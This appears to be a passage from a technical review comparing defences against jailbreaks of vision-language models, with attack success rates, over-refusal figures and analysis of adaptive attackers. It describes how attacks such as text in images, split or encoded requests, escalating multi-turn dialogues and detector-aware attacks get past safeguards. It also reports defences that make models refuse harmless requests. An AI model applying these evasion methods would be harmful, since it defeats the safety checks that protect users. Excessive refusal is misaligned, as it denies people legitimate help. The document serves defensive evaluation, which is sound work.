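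Weng and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2024, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and six open VLMs that are now old: LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, Qwen-VL, InstructBLIP and two sizes of MiniGPT-4. They tested three structure-based attacks (FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and HADES) and three that optimised the image's pixels, either on a substitute model or by querying the target.

Weng and colleagues tested AdaShield, JailGuard and CIDER, along with fine-tuning on VLGuard. JailGuard and CIDER only detect attacks, so the researchers made the system refuse whenever either flagged an input. They used HarmBench's classifier to judge the answers.

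| Measure | No defence | VLGuard | JailGuard | CIDER | AdaShield-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, FigStep (%) | 25.1 | 8.5 | 12.0 | – | 0.9 |
| ASR, MM-SafetyBench (%) | 22.2 | 7.5 | 11.7 | – | 2.0 |
| ASR, small perturbations (%) | 36.5 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 4.3 | – |
| ASR, ImgJP (optimised noise) (%) | 42.1 | 2.3 | 20.8 | 2.7 | – |
| MM-Vet, LLaVA-1.5 | 30.6 | 30.7 | 28.5 | 19.1 | 15.2 |
| MM-Vet, LLaVA-1.6 | 30.5 | 33.3 | 29.8 | 26.2 | 37.2 |
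| MM-Vet, Qwen-VL | 49.2 | 50.4 | 24.6 | 29.2 | 49.5 |
| MM-Vet, MiniGPT-4-7B | 22.7 | 20.2 | 4.4 | 13.0 | 20.3 |

The ASRs are averages over six models, or four for VLGuard. AdaShield and CIDER did very well on the attacks they were built for, but Weng and colleagues didn't test either on the other family of attacks. JailGuard was the only inference-time defence tested against every attack, and it was the weakest. It used only random rotation instead of the default mix of alterations.

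JailGuard detected 79.5% of FigStep attacks on Qwen-VL but only 26.5% on LLaVA-1.5. Qwen-VL had the lowest average ASR without a defence, which supports the idea that JailGuard depends on the model's own tendency to refuse. With JailGuard, MiniGPT-4-7B's MM-Vet score fell from 22.7 to 4.4, which suggests that JailGuard often mistook ordinary questions to that model for attacks.

AdaShield-A changed usefulness scores far more in Weng and colleagues' tests than in its own paper. It is meant to leave most harmless inputs unchanged, and in the original paper LLaVA-1.5-13B lost only half a point on MM-Vet. In the later tests, LLaVA-1.5 lost half its score and LLaVA-1.6 gained almost seven points. Changes that large suggest that the later setup added safety text to harmless questions much more often than the original did. Weng and colleagues describe the effect on usefulness as minimal to positive,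 which overlooks LLaVA-1.5's loss.

The choice of judge also affects the measured ASR. With GPT-4 as the judge, FigStep's average ASR without a defence was 51.7%, about twice the classifier's figure. Weng and colleagues think GPT-4 counts a description of harmful material in the image as harm, even if the model never answers the request. Some of the low rates also reflect incompetence. FigStep had a low ASR on MiniGPT-4 partly because the model misread the task as a request to draw a picture.

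### OmniSafeBench-MM: thirteen defences on GPT-4o

*OmniSafeBench-MM*, which Jia and colleagues released in December 2025, covers 50 risk categories in nine domains. Its requests are phrased as questions, commands and statements, each with a generated picture. The toolbox includes 13 attacks and 15 defences, and the experiments cover 18 models.

The benchmark scores each answer for harmfulness H from 1 to 10, and for relevance A and detail D from 1 to 5. An attack succeeds if

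H ≥ 3, A ≥ 3 and D ≥ 3.

An answer with scores of 8, 5 and 2 therefore counts as a failed attack, because it is too vague to use. This makes the ASRs lower than those from a judge that checks only whether the answer is harmful.

The table shows ASRs for nine of the 13 defences tested on GPT-4o. The average weights the four attacks equally. CS-DJ distracts the model with a cluttered image, MML encodes the request, and HIMRD splits the request between the image and the text, as in case D.

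| Defence | CS-DJ (%) | FigStep (%) | MML (%) | HIMRD (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.00 | 9.67 | 56.60 | 12.87 | 25.5 |
| AdaShield-S | 9.07 | 1.27 | 37.93 | 1.40 | 12.4 |
| ECSO | 13.20 | 8.27 | 27.47 | 5.67 | 13.7 |
| JailGuard | 3.13 | 9.13 | 56.13 | 10.07 | 19.6 |
| CIDER | 3.20 | 9.20 | 55.47 | 10.13 | 19.5 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 19.07 | 8.47 | 55.60 | 3.00 | 21.5 |
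| Llama Guard 4 | 21.60 | 9.40 | 55.67 | 1.27 | 22.0 |
| QGuard | 18.67 | 2.60 | 0.13 | 1.13 | 5.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 18.40 | 8.53 | 19.93 | 7.60 | 13.6 |
| MLLM-Protector | 14.87 | 4.60 | 0.27 | 3.73 | 5.9 |

MML largely determines the averages. Most defences that examine the input barely affected it, presumably because they couldn't read the encoded request. MLLM-Protector and Llama Guard 3 examine the answer, where the harm is in plain words. But that isn't always enough, since ShieldLM, another classifier of answers, left the ASR at 56.27%. (The paper's text describes ShieldLM's results as consistently low, which its own table contradicts.)

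QGuard, which judges an input by asking a set of questions about it, blocked nearly every MML attack without seeing the model's answer. It may have interpreted the requests correctly, or it may flag anything in that format. The results count only successful attacks, so they don't show whether QGuard would also block a harmless request in the same format.

Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 helped more than 11 of the 13 defences did. GPT-5 without any of them averaged 8.6% on the same four attacks. Newer models aren't always safer, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 32.3%, higher than undefended GPT-4o.

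Jia and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on VLGuard, which cut the ASR of FigStep from 15.47% to zero and that of HIMRD from 20.20% to 1.20%. The ASR of MML rose from 0.67% to 1.13%, and they suggest that safety training may create new weaknesses. But the MML figures are consistent with 10 and 17 successes in 1,500 attempts, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

### MTMCS-Bench: harm that develops over a conversation

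All of these tests assess one question at a time. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 12,032 dialogues, each with three user turns about a picture. In an escalation, the user begins with harmless questions and reveals a harmful aim only at the end. In a context switch, the user states a harmful aim at the start, then asks questions that would be innocent on their own.

Each unsafe conversation is paired with a safe one that has the same picture and two of the same three turns. One pair shows hikers near the edge of a cliff. The unsafe conversation escalates to a last question whose answer would help someone cause a fall, while in the safe one the user asks about safety equipment. This is case D spread over a conversation, and a defence can't pass by reacting to the picture alone.

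GPT-5-mini scores the answers from 1 to 5. The safety score covers the unsafe conversations and rewards a model for stopping once the harmful aim is clear, but not for refusing earlier. The helpfulness score covers the safe twins. The researchers report that both scores are consistent with human judgement.

They tested five defences on Qwen3-VL-8B, including Self-Exam, which has the model check its own answer; CoT+Agg, which prompts it to reason step by step; and DPP (Defensive Prompt Patch), which adds a safety prompt.

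| Defence | Safety: escalation | Safety: context switch | Helpfulness: escalation | Helpfulness: context switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.42 | 2.87 | 3.59 | 3.65 |
| Self-Exam | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 3.62 |
| Immune | 2.46 | 3.53 | 3.43 | 2.77 |
| CoT+Agg | 2.54 | 2.66 | 2.71 | 2.76 |
| DPP | 3.74 | 4.05 | 3.57 | 3.84 |
| AdaShield-A | 3.49 | 3.89 | 3.49 | 3.64 |

The two safety prompts improved safety most and barely reduced helpfulness. With DPP, this small open model scored higher on escalation than GPT 5.2 without a defence, which scored 3.40, although GPT 5.2 was well ahead on context switches, at 4.50. Immune, which corrects each word using a reward model, barely helped with escalation and made the model much less helpful in the safe counterparts of context switches.

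In the benchmark, the model must also pick the user's intention from four options. On unsafe context switches, DPP lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 54.0%, and AdaShield-A to 51.3%. Liu and colleagues infer that the prompts make the model more conservative without helping it recognise intentions. That agrees with the general shift towards refusal that Long and colleagues found with safety prompts. But a model that was only more conservative should also be less helpful in the safe conversations, and with DPP it wasn't. Perhaps a model that has been told to avoid harm is less likely to select an option that describes a harmful aim.

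### Rankings that hold and rankings that reverse

Safety prompts do consistently well against harmful text in images. AdaShield-A had the lowest ASR on FigStep in MMJ-Bench, and AdaShield-S had the lowest of all 13 defences on GPT-4o. But safety prompts depend on the VLM following the instruction, as the weak results from Long and colleagues' system prompt and from SHIELD show. JailGuard had the lowest ASR on CS-DJ but otherwise did poorly in both benchmarks.

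Whether the safety prompt, AdaShield-S, does better than MLLM-Protector depends on the attacks. AdaShield-S had the lower average on LLaVA, and MLLM-Protector had the lower average on GPT-4o. But MLLM-Protector did better on GPT-4o only against MML, which encodes requests, and AdaShield-S did better against the other three attacks. The choice between them on GPT-4o therefore depends on whether an operator expects encoded requests.

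Immune and AdaShield also rank differently across studies. Ghosal and colleagues, who developed Immune, found that its average ASR was less than half that of AdaShield's fixed prompt. In *MTMCS-Bench*, AdaShield's adaptive version did better than Immune on all four scores. Immune's reward model may not suit conversations in which each answer looks harmless by itself.

How much VLGuard appears to reduce a model's usefulness depends on which harmless questions are used to test it. In MMJ-Bench, fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on VLGuard left its MM-Vet score unchanged. Long and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on a similar mixture and tested it on MOSSBench, whose harmless requests look alarming, as in case C. The share of requests the model answered fell from 97% to 58%.

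### When a second defence helps

Different defences miss different attacks, so an operator may want to use two. How much the second one adds depends on how many attacks it catches that the first one misses.

Suppose that detector 1 misses 20% of attacks, detector 2 misses 30%, and the system blocks an input if either raises an alarm. If m_1 and m_2 are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, the share of attacks that get past both is

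m_1 m_2 + ρ √[m_1(1 − m_1) m_2(1 − m_2)].

If the two detectors miss attacks independently, ρ is zero and 6% of attacks get through both. With a correlation of 0.5, about 15% do. If detector 2 misses everything that detector 1 misses, 20% get through, the same as with detector 1 alone.

Combining the detectors raises more false alarms whether or not their misses are correlated. If the detectors wrongly flag 5% and 8% of harmless inputs, and these errors are independent, the pair wrongly flags 1 − 0.95 × 0.92, or 12.6%. Among 10,000 inputs with 100 attacks, detector 1 alone catches 80 attacks and raises 495 false alarms. With independent misses, the pair catches 94 attacks and raises about 1,247 false alarms, or about 54 more false alarms for each extra attack caught. With a correlation of 0.5 between the misses, that figure rises to about 156.

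If the system instead blocks only inputs that both detectors flag, false alarms drop to 0.4%, or about 40 inputs, but it catches only 56% of attacks, assuming all errors are independent. ETA uses this rule, which explains why it has a low false-alarm rate and is easy to get past.

The results on GPT-4o show that different defences can miss largely the same attacks. JailGuard, CIDER, GuardReasoner-VL, LlavaGuard, Llama Guard 4 and ShieldLM each lowered the ASR of MML by less than 1.2 points. Even if no two had caught the same attack, the six together would have lowered it only from 56.6% to about 52%. AdaShield-S and MLLM-Protector are a more promising pair. If adding one never weakened the other, the average ASR over the four attacks would be at most 3.0%. That condition might not hold, because AdaShield-S's safety prompt changes the wording of the answers that MLLM-Protector judges.

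### What happened when researchers combined defences

Long and colleagues tested 28 individual and combined defences on LLaVA-1.5. They expected two defences that both make the model more cautious to reinforce each other, at the expense of harmless requests. Pairing one of these with a method that helps the model tell harm from harmlessness should give a better balance. (They call the first kind of combination "inter-mechanism" and the second "intra-mechanism", the reverse of what one would expect.)

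The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Defence | Harmful requests refused, MM-SafetyBench (%) | Harmful requests refused, MOSSBench (%) | Harmless requests answered, MOSSBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 14 | 97 |
| Example refusals | 15 | 37 | 95 |
| Safety fine-tuning on SPA-VL | 20 | 50 | 88 |
| Examples and fine-tuning | 60 | 65 | 77 |
| AdaShield wording | 12 | 32 | 96 |
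| Stating the user's intention first | 7 | 20 | 99 |
| Wording and intention | 36 | 51 | 86 |
| Wording and caption | 34 | 53 | 79 |
| Wording and caption, image removed | 96 | 93 | 16 |

Several combinations did much better than the detector example would suggest. If the examples and the fine-tuning had caused refusals independently, the combined refusal rate on MM-SafetyBench would have been 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, but it was 60%. Adding their effects on the log-odds, as in Zhang and colleagues' account of example refusals, predicts 41%, which is still too low. Two detectors make separate decisions, but these two defences push the same model towards refusal, so a push that is too weak alone may be enough when combined with another.

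Combining similar prompts achieved little. The examples, the AdaShield wording and a long safety policy together produced a 15% refusal rate on MM-SafetyBench, the same as the examples alone.

The predicted better balance appeared on only one of the two benchmarks. With the wording and the stated intention together, the model still answered 97% of MM-SafetyBench's harmless requests, but on MOSSBench the share fell from 97% to 86%. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the six example exchanges alone did slightly better on MOSSBench than this pair, refusing 52% of harmful requests and answering 92% of harmless ones, compared with 49% and 90%. The pair also takes longer, raising the smaller model's average time for a harmless question from 3.56 to 5.15 seconds.

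Removing the image made the smaller model refuse almost everything, harmless requests included. All these figures come from matching refusal phrases.

### A fair test against an attacker who knows the defence

None of these comparisons includes an adaptive attacker, one who tailors attacks to the defence in use. A detector that misses 6% of a fixed set of attacks may offer little protection against someone who can keep trying.

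For n harmful requests q_1 … q_n, the adaptive ASR is

(1/n) Σ max_{x ∈ B} J(q_i, D(x, q_i)),

where D is the whole defended system, J the judge, and B the set of inputs that the attacker can find within a stated budget. For simplicity, x here covers both the image and any changes to the wording.

Under this formula, the attacker should know the method, its settings and its thresholds, since a defence that works only while these are secret may fail once they leak. An attack succeeds only if it gets past any detector and the system returns a harmful answer. The attacker's budget must be large enough for a serious search. For a defence that makes random choices, the budget also includes the number of attempts. The test must use the threshold the operator would use and report its false-alarm rate.

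An adaptive attacker can also use the ordinary attack, so a proper adaptive ASR can't be lower than the ordinary one. *GuardAlign*'s test fails this check, because its supposedly adaptive attacks succeeded less often than those in the standard benchmark.

Several other VLM defences have faced attackers with some knowledge of them:

- ASTRA had the most demanding test and lost most of its protection on Qwen2-VL.
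- SmoothVLM held up against an attacker who knew how it masks images, although only for patches and with one optimiser.
- The gated defence by Zhang and colleagues, which adds example refusals to risky prompts, lost much of its benefit when the attacker also targeted its classifier.
- JailGuard's adaptive test used only text and a limited attack.

Defences reported as strong have failed against adaptive attackers, as Derya and Sunar recount in *Revisiting JBShield* (2026).

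They also built and tested a replacement for one of them, a text-model defence called JBShield. The new detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), measures the cosine between a prompt's activations and the model's refusal direction. It does this at three layers and the last five positions, which gives a list f of 15 numbers. From 100 harmless and 100 openly harmful requests, it learns the mean μ and covariance Σ of f for each group. The distance of a new prompt from a group is

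d = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)],

which is large when the numbers are unusual for that group. RTV flags a prompt that is far from both groups. A plain harmful request therefore passes, and the model has to refuse it unaided.

On Llama-3-8B, RTV had an AUROC of 0.99 against the attack that had defeated JBShield. It detected all 164 attacks at a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, and 81% of the attacks at a threshold meant to flag 1%. An attacker with full knowledge of RTV succeeded on 7% of requests and needed about 13 times as much computation as the earlier attack.

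RTV is weaker than JBShield on some standard attacks. It detected 58% of prompts from PAIR, which rewrites requests in fluent prose, while JBShield detected 77%. On another attack, AutoDAN, RTV detected 72% and JBShield 97%. JBShield had an advantage because it was calibrated on examples of each attack, while RTV used none. Derya and Sunar tested RTV on a single text model and designed the adaptive attacks themselves, so an outside attacker might do better than the 7% those attacks achieved.
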